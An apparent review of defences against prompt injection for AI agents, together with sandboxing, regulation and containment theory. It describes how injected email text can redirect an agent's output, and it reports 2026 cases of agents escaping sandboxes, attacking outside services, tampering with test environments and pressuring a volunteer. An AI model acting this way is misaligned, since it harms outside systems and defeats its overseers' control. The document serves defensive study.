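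In one test, a malicious ride-hailing app made an ordinary assistant add $10 to a competitor's fares. The attack failed under IsolateGPT because the malicious app's instructions never reached the model handling the competitor.

Wu and colleagues also ran 1,598 attacks, most of them from a benchmark called InjecAgent. Without isolation, 20.2% succeeded. With IsolateGPT, 7.6% produced a permission request, always with a warning. Whether those attacks would have succeeded depends on how users respond, which the test didn't measure.

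IsolateGPT completed ordinary tasks as accurately as the version without isolation. It added less than 30% to the response time for about three-quarters of queries, but queries that needed 10 to 13 apps took 127 seconds on average instead of 58. In a sample of queries, it cost 1.85 times as much to run.

IsolateGPT doesn't protect an app from its own inputs. A malicious email can still take over the mail app, although the damage should stay within that app. The hub also trusts each app's description of itself. Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025) showed in *ACE* that a dishonest description could influence the hub's plan. They proposed drafting the plan from the user's request alone, before the system looks at any app.

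### Fixing the plan before reading the mail

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, also plans from the user's request alone, and it keeps the planning model away from emails, files and web pages as well. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes its two models. A "privileged" model sees the request and writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A "quarantined" model reads the untrusted text, but it has no tools and can only return a value, such as a date or an address. Willison proposed this division in 2023.

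CaMeL adds an interpreter, an ordinary program that runs the plan and calls the tools. The interpreter tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks the tags against rules that developers have written.

Suppose a user writes, "send the report to the address in Anna's mail".

1. The privileged model plans to fetch Anna's mail, have the quarantined model find an address in it, open the report and send it to that address. It has not seen the mail.
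2. The interpreter fetches the mail and tags its text as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model reads the mail and returns one address, which inherits the tag.
4. The interpreter checks the tags on the address and the report, and then either sends the report or refuses.

Now suppose the mail contains a malicious instruction, perhaps because Anna forwarded a stranger's text. An instruction to forward the whole inbox would fail, because the plan has no such step and the quarantined model that reads the mail can't add one. The instruction can't replace the report with another file either, but it can cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's address. The plan would then run as written and send the report to the attacker, unless a rule blocked the last step.

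A rule that recipients must come from a trusted source would stop it. Nikolaou and colleagues write such a rule for direct messages as:

AG(call_send_direct_message ⇒ recipient_trusted)

AG means "at every point on every possible path through the plan". This rule also blocks the honest request, because Anna's real address comes from the same mail and has the same tag. In a similar example from Nikolaou and colleagues, an agent looks up Bob's address in a chat channel, and their checker rejects the plan even though there is no attack.

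A rule about who may read the report works better here. If the report's tag lists everyone in the company as a reader, the interpreter can send the report to any colleague and refuse all other addresses. An attacker could then only redirect it to the wrong colleague. If Anna wanted the report sent to a private address, the user would have to approve that. A user who tells an agent to use whatever address is in an email is trusting whoever wrote the email, and the tags can't show whether that trust is justified.

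The usual benchmark for these designs is AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack settings, and attacks to insert into them. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on the ordinary tasks, without attacks, it completed 49. In 22 of the others, the plan didn't do what the user had asked, and in at least 17 the rules blocked harmless work.

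CaMeLoT, their extension of CaMeL, checks the agent's plan before it runs, so that a rule doesn't stop the agent halfway through a job. It can also enforce rules about the plan as a whole, such as requiring an agent that opens an incident ticket to later resolve it or pass it on. CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans that its developers wrote for a security team's agent, and a simplified CaMeL caught one, but the developers chose those plans to show what CaMeL can't express. CaMeLoT could reproduce only 22 of CaMeL's 28 rules for AgentDojo, because the rest depend on facts that nobody knows in advance, such as who can read a shared file when the agent sends it.

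### Labels on data

A CaMeL plan can't depend on what the agent finds. If a user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list, nobody can write the plan without reading the list. FIDES, a Microsoft design, allows such tasks under restrictions. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, label each piece of data as trusted or untrusted, and with the people who may read it. Text that draws on two documents gets the stricter label. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read the other, the people who may read the result are:

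{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

FIDES replaces untrusted text with a variable name, which the planning model can pass to tools without seeing the text. If the model opens the variable, its whole context counts as untrusted, and the rules block actions such as payments.

The system can also have a quarantined model answer a narrow question, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. A yes or no is too short to contain an instruction, so a rule can let the agent act on it. An attacker could still cause a wrong answer, such as a yes that makes the agent add a meeting nobody wanted.

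In AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, an unprotected agent carried out 152 attacks, while FIDES allowed 21 with its rules switched off and none with them on. It allowed none partly because Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. In real use, someone would have to predict which data an attacker might use.

The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

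| Setting | No protection | Same agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES lost nearly half of the banking tasks, many of them by design. A typical task is to read a file and follow its instructions, which may include making a payment, and FIDES is designed to stop agents from following such instructions in untrusted files. The travel losses were due more to GPT-4o, which often mishandled the variables. With o1, a stronger OpenAI model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Both models are now old, and a current one would probably make fewer mistakes with the variables, but FIDES would still block the same payments.

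In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), several of whom built FIDES, consider comparisons like this one unfair. Real products rarely let an unprotected agent act freely, and usually require a person's approval for actions that matter. In tests with OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent under that requirement completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks without needing any approvals, while FIDES completed 50.1%. Prudentia, a new version of FIDES whose model knows the rules and takes them into account when planning, completed 59.1%.

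Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a document once, so that the actions that follow from it need no separate approval. For a to-do list with ten items, one approval replaces ten, but a single mistaken approval could let through ten harmful actions.

CaMeL and FIDES would probably not have saved the stranger's gym booking. They check for the influence of untrusted text, but in that case the agent simply made a mistake. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that such checks don't catch a model that misreads its task.

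### Rules about the action itself

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name that could have prevented the cancellation. Each rule names a tool and the arguments it may receive, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. For a request to book a class, sensible rules would allow the booking function but not the cancel function.

Writing new rules for every request would be tedious, so a language model drafts them from the request and proposes changes as the agent works. An ordinary program that solves logical problems then compares the new rules, P′, with the old ones, P. The change only narrows the agent's permissions if:

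allowed(P′) ⊆ allowed(P)

This means P already allowed every call that P′ allows. Progent applies such changes at once. A change that adds permissions needs approval, either from a person or through a setting the operator has chosen.

In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the agent may only search for that email. One item on the list is to post a summary of recent mail to the user's Slack account, so the agent needs approval to read mail and post messages. Once it learns the user's Slack name, the rules allow messages only to that name. Then the agent reads an email containing an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if this instruction fools the model that drafts the rules, the agent would need a new permission to send email, which the approver can refuse.

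With Progent, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another, ASB. Shi and colleagues report that agents remained about as useful as before. On AgentDojo, only 6% of rule changes needed approval.

Comparing the old and new rules can't show whether the first set was too broad. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent doesn't address attacks on an agent's written answers and that its guarantees depend on correct and complete rules.

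Rules like these also need tools with clear meanings. An agent using a web browser has only clicks and keystrokes, and the same click can do different things on different pages. *ceLLMate* (2025) therefore applies its rules to the requests that the browser sends to a website. The browser has to send an order to the shop's server no matter how the agent makes the purchase, and ceLLMate can block that request. This resembles a proxy that filters by path and type of request, but the rules correspond to actions on a particular site. Someone has to work out which request places an order and which only displays the basket, and check again when the site changes.

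### Permissions that end with the step

An agent that needs a permission for one step may keep it for the rest of the job. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, June 2026) proposed a system called PORTICO that withdraws such permissions when the step is finished, whereas short-lived credentials expire after a fixed time.

Each job has a contract that lists what the agent may use from the start and what it may request later. In one example, a coding agent has to add a time limit to one file and carry the change over to a second. It starts with access to the first file and its tests. When it requests the second file, PORTICO issues a temporary permission that expires once the tests pass. The agent can't argue its way to a renewal, which requires a new event from outside the model, such as a person's approval. A file of unrelated notes is never available, because the contract doesn't list it.

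PORTICO rejected all ten attempts to reuse an expired permission, while an otherwise identical system that never withdrew permissions allowed all ten. This mainly confirms that the software works, and doesn't measure how often agents misuse old permissions in practice. In another test, agents ran into 67 refusals when they saw only the actions currently open to them, compared with 84 when they saw all actions.

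After an agent loses permission to read a file, anything it has already read from that file stays in its context. PORTICO also needs an accurate description of what each tool can do, which is hard to write for a shell command that may change many files.

### Undoing what an agent did

Rollback lets the agent act and then restores an earlier state if something goes wrong. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a July review of 39 papers, covers three rollback systems. DeltaBox saves only what changed between steps, so it can restore an earlier state within milliseconds. A second groups an agent's actions into units that it can reverse completely, and its developer reports that this worked every time in tests. YoloFS holds an agent's file changes in a staging area where they can still be corrected. Its designers had studied 290 public reports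 of agents misusing files and found that users often had to choose between unrestricted access and constant approval requests.

These systems can restore a deleted folder, but they can't recall a sent email or make a password secret again after a stranger has seen it. A payment comes back only if the recipient or the bank returns it. Taking down the malicious package that Mythos 5 published did nothing for the systems that had already run it.

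Rollback can also cause mistakes if it undoes only some of an action's effects. If an agent books a flight and the sandbox then returns to its state before the booking, the agent no longer has a record of the booking and may book the flight again.

Actions that nobody can undo need a check beforehand. IsolateGPT requires the user's consent before an app sends an email or buys something. An operator could also hold outgoing mail for ten minutes so that someone can cancel it, but this helps only if someone looks at the mail in that time.

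### How far the results can be compared

| Design | Test | Effect on attacks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| IsolateGPT | Extended InjecAgent, GPT-4 | From 20.2% to between 0 and 7.6%, depending on the user | Slow with many apps; 1.85 times the running cost |
| CaMeL | AgentDojo, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Not part of this test | Rules blocked at least 17 of 97 harmless tasks |
| FIDES | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | From 152 successful attacks to none | Banking tasks completed fell from 98.8% to 52.5% |
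| Progent | AgentDojo | From 39.9% to 1.0% | Approval for 6% of rule changes |
| PORTICO | Its own coding tasks | Reuse of expired permissions fell from 10 of 10 to none | Someone must write a contract for each job |

This table can't show which design is best. The review by Rashidi includes five papers on isolation and six on access control, and none of them tests its design against one from the other group on a shared benchmark. These papers therefore don't show whether IsolateGPT or PORTICO would stop more of the same attacks, or how much an operator would gain by using both. CaMeL, FIDES and Progent are easier to compare because all three have AgentDojo results, but the models and the ways of counting differ. Rashidi did not repeat any experiments. The search was also not exhaustive, so a direct comparison may exist elsewhere.

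Most of these tests also used a fixed set of attacks. This is a serious weakness when testing a filter, because a differently worded attack may get past it. It matters less for FIDES, because the wording of an attack doesn't change what the rules allow. FIDES depends much more on whether the labels and rules are correct.

### Who writes the rules?

Developers write the rules for CaMeL and FIDES, a language model drafts them for Progent, and PORTICO needs a contract for every job. IsolateGPT leaves many decisions to the user. Rashidi found that every enforcement design in the review assumes that a trustworthy author has specified the rules correctly, and that none of the papers studies what happens when the rules are wrong.

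There is some evidence that rules are often wrong. The review describes a study of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands that developers published on GitHub. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists could be bypassed, depending on the type of gap the researchers looked for. The author of such a list has to think of every dangerous command. Progent blocks whatever its rules don't allow, so these percentages don't apply to it, but its rules can still allow too much. Pirch and colleagues concluded from their tests that running such agents securely takes detailed knowledge and careful configuration.

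People are more likely to notice rules that are too strict than rules that are too loose, because users complain when a strict rule makes the agent fail at something. A rule that is too loose causes no visible problem until an attacker or a confused agent uses the gap. Rules that people adjust in response to complaints will therefore tend to get looser, which may be one reason nearly all automated GitHub workflows have more permissions than they need.

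Correct rules can still permit actions nobody wanted. Rashidi describes a study of about 7,500 runs in which agents did harmless tasks. When the researchers removed a statement of the task's scope from the prompt, the share of runs in which Claude Code did something extra rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. None of the access-control papers in the review tested its design on actions like these.

Progent would probably stop some of an agent's mistakes, such as cancelling a class when the user asked only for a booking. It helps less when the user asks the agent to cancel a class without giving the booking number, because the model that drafts the rules has to find the right number and can make the same mistake as the agent. The booking service has a record of whose booking it is and could block anyone else from cancelling it.

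## What do laws, standards and company policies require?

The main American and European laws on advanced AI mostly concern the theft of model weights and the reporting of serious incidents, and do not specify how a company must isolate an agent. An older standard for ordinary computer systems and AI companies' own policies set more detailed requirements for isolation, but the standard rarely binds AI companies, and the companies can change their policies.

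### The baseline for ordinary systems

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalog of security controls called Special Publication 800-53. Federal agencies must apply it to most of their systems, and many contractors must do so under their contracts. For everyone else it is voluntary, so it generally doesn't bind an AI company that tests an unreleased model on its own servers. Agencies start from a low, moderate or high baseline set of controls, depending on how much harm a failure would do. Four of the controls in the catalog deal directly with isolation.

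The least-privilege control applies to programs acting for users as well as to users, so it already covers AI agents. But applying it requires somebody to work out what access a task needs, which is difficult when an agent does the task.

Boundary protection requires an organization to control traffic at the outer edge of a system and at important points inside it, and to connect to outside networks only through managed connections. At the moderate and high baselines, the organization must also block all traffic it has not specifically allowed. These requirements apply to agents as written, and a tester who followed them would probably have found the open connections in Irregular's environments. They might have helped OpenAI less, because its package service was arguably a permitted managed connection.

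The process isolation control requires a system to keep programs separate while they run, for instance by giving each its own area of memory. Ordinary operating systems already do this, and a container easily meets the requirement. The control therefore adds little protection against an agent that attacks the kernel.

A detonation chamber is an isolated environment where an organization opens suspicious attachments or runs untrusted programs to see what they do. It is the closest of the four to an agent's sandbox, but none of the three baselines includes it. It is also meant for a short inspection before the organization accepts or discards a file, whereas an agent does its real work inside its sandbox, sometimes for many hours and with credentials.

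### NIST's unfinished work on agents

NIST is adapting these controls to AI through "overlays", which its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines as complete sets of controls and guidance tailored from the baselines. NIST plans five overlays, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents. NIST says organizations may use "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as they like, so the overlays will not bind private companies by themselves.

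The work is moving slowly. NIST published the concept paper in August 2025 and hoped to issue a first public draft early in the fiscal year that began that October. In January 2026 it released an annotated outline, which covers predictive AI, not agents. The next update on the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, is dated October 20, 2026, and concerns the name, after an executive order told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The page lists no draft for agents.

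In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public for advice on securing AI agents, including how to limit what they can access, but the request doesn't impose any requirements.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. The strictest duties apply to developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These developers must provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, and report serious incidents.

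The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused.

The Code's security commitments mostly concern model weights. A signatory must state which attackers it intends to withstand, including insiders, and protect unreleased weights from them. The Code suggests sandboxing models as one way to reduce the risk that a model copies out its own weights. This is the closest that any law or government code covered here comes to requiring a sandbox, but its purpose is only to protect weights. The agents in the 2026 incidents did their damage by attacking other computer systems, and the Code sets no isolation standard for preventing such attacks.

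Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model within five days of learning of the model's role. It is less certain whether this requirement covers a research model that the developer never intended to release. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites legal analysis that the Act covers AI used only inside a company, with narrow exceptions, but finds that nobody has worked out how the Act's duties apply while a model is running.

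### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its requirements apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they secure unreleased model weights. The framework must also cover risks from using models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. A company could describe its sandboxes to meet this requirement, but the act doesn't require sandboxing.

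California law requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of weights and loss of control count only if they cause death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The attack on Hugging Face, the most serious containment failure of 2026, may not have been reportable. It injured nobody, and lawyers could argue about whether agents that created unauthorized accounts had deceived OpenAI.

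SB 53 gives some company promises legal force. A large developer must follow the framework it publishes under the act, and can be fined up to $1 million for each violation. But the company writes the framework itself and can change it if it publishes its reasons. The framework can also be separate from the company's wider safety policy, as Anthropic's is, so the act doesn't necessarily cover every promise in that policy.

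New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law, except that it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It does not mention isolating agents either.

### Voluntary commitments in Britain and Washington

Britain has no statute on advanced AI, and Ansari classifies the country's planned code for the most capable models as "emerging, non-statutory". The government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, from January 2025, is also voluntary. It calls for giving an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, and for keeping development and model tuning in separate environments. These measures cover part of containment, but the code sets no minimum strength for a sandbox. AISI's sandboxing protocol is also voluntary guidance for testers.

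Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and describes the commitments as voluntary. The commitments include internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making them binding. An auditor could examine a company's sandboxes under such an agreement, but would need a standard to judge them by.

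The federal government also has a framework for vetting models before release. Participation is optional, and in August the White House had no plans to publish the framework, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

### What the companies promise

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sorts dangerous abilities into levels. For most models, it focuses on safeguards before release, but if a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI must also have sufficient safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. OpenAI's leaders can reject the recommendations of the internal group that oversees the framework, and a board committee supervises the leaders' decisions.

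In August 2026, OpenAI decided that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, then an upcoming model. Astra therefore triggered the framework's strictest requirements, although a different model had broken out and Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. This suggests that the threshold was too high or that OpenAI measured against it too late. OpenAI has said it will revise the framework.

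OpenAI's newer commitments are more specific about isolation. In November, it described offline training environments as part of the redesign it began after the attack. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and research systems can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That is much faster than in September, when OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an agent that had reached the internet from a training sandbox, even though its 30-minute rule for severe alerts was already in place (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). However, the 35 seconds start at the order to stop and exclude the time it takes to notice a problem.

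Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. CoSAI reports that the new version replaced separate capability thresholds for each type of danger with a public safety roadmap. The roadmap's security goals include limiting internet access to an allowlist and preventing accidental exposure of systems to the internet. Anthropic describes everything in the roadmap as a goal, not a firm commitment. CoSAI says that several of the controls it recommends are still only plans at the companies closest to needing them.

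The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, links levels of dangerous ability in a model to levels of protection against theft of its weights. It also considers models that might resist their operators' attempts to direct them or shut them down, and proposes monitoring such models' reasoning, but it sets no standard for isolating agents.

### A pause at OpenAI and a delay at Anthropic

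Right after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It reviewed each type of work before allowing that work to resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its scores, on the latest models it intended to release.

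This pause was partial. Smaller training runs and tests continued, but OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the new security requirements brought "great cost and delays" to research. Monitoring alone adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. By late October, OpenAI said it had resumed frontier training.

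In September, OpenAI went further and proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a risk is acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls this an aspiration, and the framework for it was still being prepared.

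On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large collection of data. In the announcement, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei said the two main reasons were to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

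OpenAI's pause was more directly about containment than Anthropic's delay, because OpenAI used the pause to strengthen the environments its agents had broken out of. Anthropic's delay may prevent theft of the weights, but it doesn't by itself improve the sandboxes in which Claude runs code. No law required either company to stop, and each decided for itself when its security was good enough to continue.

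### The requirements compared

| Requirement | Legal force | Boundary it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-53 | Binding on US federal agencies; voluntary for most others | Access, networks and separation of programs |
| NIST overlays for agents | None; no draft yet | Planned controls for single agents and groups of agents |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The Act binds; signing the Code is voluntary | Mainly weights, with sandboxes as an example; incident reports |
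| California's SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Weights and incident reports; no isolation standard |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 |
| British AI cybersecurity code | Voluntary | An AI system's permissions; separate development environments |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Controls and oversight within companies |
| OpenAI's policies | Company policy* | Isolation of training and tests; weights |
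| Anthropic's policy and roadmap | Company policy*; the roadmap sets goals | Weights; internet access |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Company policy* | Mainly weights |

*California can enforce a promise if the company includes it in the framework it publishes under SB 53.

### Should isolation standards be binding?

Much of the harm from a failed test falls on outsiders. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in how OpenAI isolated its agents. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues against letting the industry regulate itself and notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race that Amodei wanted to slow.

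Competition also gives companies a reason to want binding rules. Amodei writes that the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that spends six weeks on security gives up a large part of any lead. A binding rule would slow its US rivals too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation on risk assessments, testing and audits, independent evaluators inside companies, and the pace of development. None of these proposals would set an isolation standard, but evaluators with the same access as employees could check whether a company was following one.

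Some requirements are simple enough to write down now. One is to check before each run that a sealed test environment has no internet connection, and better models won't make that check obsolete.

Other rules would soon become outdated. In early 2026, a regulator might reasonably have required a virtual machine around every agent. OpenAI's agents took control of a virtual machine in July, and by October the company's test agents had escaped from hardened ones, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Standards bodies work much more slowly than models improve. NIST had no draft for agents fourteen months after its concept paper, while a model that could escape from every scenario in SandboxEscapeBench appeared about two weeks after the benchmark.

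The numerical thresholds in existing laws have a similar weakness. Ansari points out that a developer can make up for less training by letting a model do more computing when it answers. An ability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ training operations might then need only 10²⁴, which is below both the European and Californian thresholds.

A rule lasts longer if it specifies a result and leaves the choice of software open. OpenAI's new requirement, for example, is that the takeover of one service must not by itself give an agent internet access, whichever sandbox is used. Checking this is difficult because inspectors need models about as capable as the ones the company is trying to contain. Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing by government agencies or organizations they license would help only if the testers had such models.

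Liability can also adapt, because what counts as reasonable care changes as engineering improves. Amodei wants developers to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they have complied with AI regulations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but thinks liability isn't enough on its own. In practice, liability depends on victims knowing who harmed them, but the first two organizations that Anthropic reached after its July review had not noticed that Claude had broken in.

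Binding standards would most improve the work of careless developers. Ansari assessed 20 ways to govern models while they run and found that commercial technology already exists for 15 of them, but that none is adequate against a highly capable state operator. A standard for developers' test environments also would not stop someone from downloading an open model such as Kimi K3 and running it without a sandbox.

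## Can isolation alone hold a highly capable system?

Long before anyone had built a very capable AI system, researchers argued about whether a sandbox could hold one. Most had in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that matches or exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task. They mostly doubted that isolation would be enough, partly because people would want to use the system's output. The incidents of 2026 provide some of the first real evidence on the question.

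### The AI-box experiments

One early proposal was to run a dangerous AI on a disconnected computer with only a text screen, watched by a person who would refuse to let it out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argued that a system much smarter than a human could probably persuade that person to release it through text alone. Others answered that they would keep saying no. He offered to test this in a private chat, with himself as the AI and the doubter as the gatekeeper. The gatekeeper could decide beforehand never to release the AI, but had to talk for at least two hours. Yudkowsky would pay $10 if he failed.

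Eliezer Yudkowsky played the first AI-box game in March 2002 against Nathan Russell. According to *AI-Box Experiment*, a short history of the game, the AI player won three of five games, and the players agreed never to disclose how. The LessWrong Wiki's *AI Boxing* reports that Justin Corwin ran 26 similar games with no time limit and also won many, but not all, of them.

If these results are genuine, they show that some people who expect to refuse will give in, but they are weak evidence of how often. Even with a random sample of gatekeepers, three wins in five games would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, and this sample wasn't random, because the gatekeepers had approached Yudkowsky. They also knew that the AI was a person and that releasing it would harm nobody. Without the transcripts, outsiders can't tell whether the winning arguments depended on that. In *shut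 up and do the impossible*, Yudkowsky quotes one skeptic who suspected fakery and another who could imagine typing "No" every few minutes while reading other web pages. The games could also understate the danger, since a real system might be more persuasive than a human player.

More recent evidence is better, and it suggests that people approve dangerous actions more from inattention than from persuasion. In Anthropic's study of permission prompts, most testers approved a clearly dangerous command without anyone trying to persuade them. In AISI's test, an agent used false identities to pressure a volunteer, but the volunteer refused. That is a single case, but the agent was real and the volunteer had something to lose.

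### When the output is the way out

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers suggested developing advanced AI inside a simulated world and studying its behavior there before giving it any contact with ours. He called such a system leakproof if no information could get out. But he conceded that a perfectly leakproof system would be impossible or at least pointless, because nobody could observe it or benefit from it. Chalmers also worried about information getting in, since a system that understands people can work out how to influence them. Developers of language models gave up the protection of keeping such information out when they trained the models on an enormous amount of human writing.

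*Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines a compromise called an Oracle AI, which only answers questions. It considers controls including physical isolation, restricted forms of answer, and resetting the system between questions. It concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. Even without hands or a network connection, an oracle affects the world through anyone who acts on its answers. The Alignment Forum's *AI Boxing (Containment)* also notes that even showing text to humans carries some risk.

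Resetting a system between conversations stops it from carrying a plan from one to the next only if it has nowhere to leave notes. OpenAI's agents found a place to leave notes in the package service, even though each run had its own container.

In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy examined how to build a container for testing an AGI with unknown abilities and motives. They warned that testing could itself be unsafe, because many goals would give a system reasons to tamper with its test environment, copy itself to the internet, or persuade its developers to do something dangerous. A container therefore has to keep the system in and the test results trustworthy. OpenAI's agents tampered with their test environment in 2026, and AISI's agent tried a similar kind of persuasion on the volunteer.

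These works share an argument that Lampson would have recognized. A customer who uses a confined program has to receive its output, and blocking that output would make the program useless. An answer of *n* bits lets a system choose among 2ⁿ possible messages. A yes or no therefore allows two messages, while a page of 3,000 characters allows more than 10⁹⁰⁰, even if English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information.

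Short answers leave little room for persuasion or hidden code, but they can still lead to serious harm, as a wrong yes or no about whether a reactor design is safe could. Whether people can check an answer without trusting the system that gave it matters more than the answer's length. A small, well-understood program can check a formal mathematical proof even if the prover is dishonest. Software is harder to check, because a program that passes all its tests may still contain a deliberate flaw. Agents are harder still, because their output is largely actions, many of which take effect before anyone has looked at them.

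### Predicting harm and the halting problem

*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) makes a more formal argument. It imagines a containment procedure that examines a program and its input, and prevents the program from running if it would harm people. The procedure needs a function that always gives a correct answer in a finite time:

Harm(*P*, *x*) = yes if running program *P* on input *x* would harm people, and no otherwise

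The argument that no such function can exist rests on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can solve this for every program. Suppose a procedure *H* could. Someone could then write a program *D* that reads the text of any program, runs *H* to determine whether that program would stop if given its own text as input, and does the opposite. If *H* outputs yes, *D* runs forever, and if *H* outputs no, *D* stops. *H* is therefore wrong about what *D* does when given its own text, so *H* can't exist.

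Alfonseca and colleagues connect the two problems by building a new program. Take any program *T* and any input *i*, and write a program *Q* that does the following:

1. Run *T* on *i*, without letting *T* affect anything else.
2. If *T* stops, do something that harms people.

*Q* harms people if and only if *T* stops, so applying the Harm function to *Q* would solve the halting problem. Since the halting problem can't be solved in general, a Harm function that works for every program can't exist, and neither can a containment procedure that depends on it. A related argument in the same paper shows that no general procedure can decide whether a program is superintelligent.

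The proof assumes that a superintelligence could run any program a computer can run, on input as complex as the state of the world. It is sound under that assumption, but it has much less bearing on sandboxes than the title suggests.

### What the proof leaves open

The same proof applies to ordinary software. Replacing "do something that harms people" with "open a network connection" shows that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program will ever go online. Yet a sandbox can easily keep a picture-resizing program offline by blocking any connection it tries to open, without predicting whether it will try. Similarly, if *Q* is on a machine where the harmful second step is impossible, nobody needs to know whether *T* stops.

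The proof also rules out only a checker that is right about every program. A checker that rejects any program it cannot classify can be right every time it approves one, but it will also reject some harmless programs. CaMeLoT works roughly like this, which is why it rejected the honest request to message Bob.

Real computers also have finite memory. A program with *n* bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ possible states, so if it has no outside input it must either stop within 2ⁿ steps or repeat a state and run forever. That makes the halting problem solvable in principle for such programs, but this isn't much use in practice because even one kilobyte of memory gives about 10²⁴⁶⁶ states.

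A time limit is a practical way to make sure an AI agent stops. A language model does a limited amount of arithmetic for each token, and the harness normally ends the loop after a maximum number of steps, so a typical agent always stops. Predicting what it will do before then is still very hard, because its actions depend on how websites, people and other programs respond to it, and a tester would have to simulate all of them accurately.

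A harder problem is that nobody can define harm precisely enough for a computer to check, and the proof assumes a definition. A payment to the wrong supplier, for instance, looks like any other payment. Physical limits on access help enforce rules about access, such as "this machine never contacts the internet", but they don't help distinguish good actions from bad ones through a channel that has to stay open.

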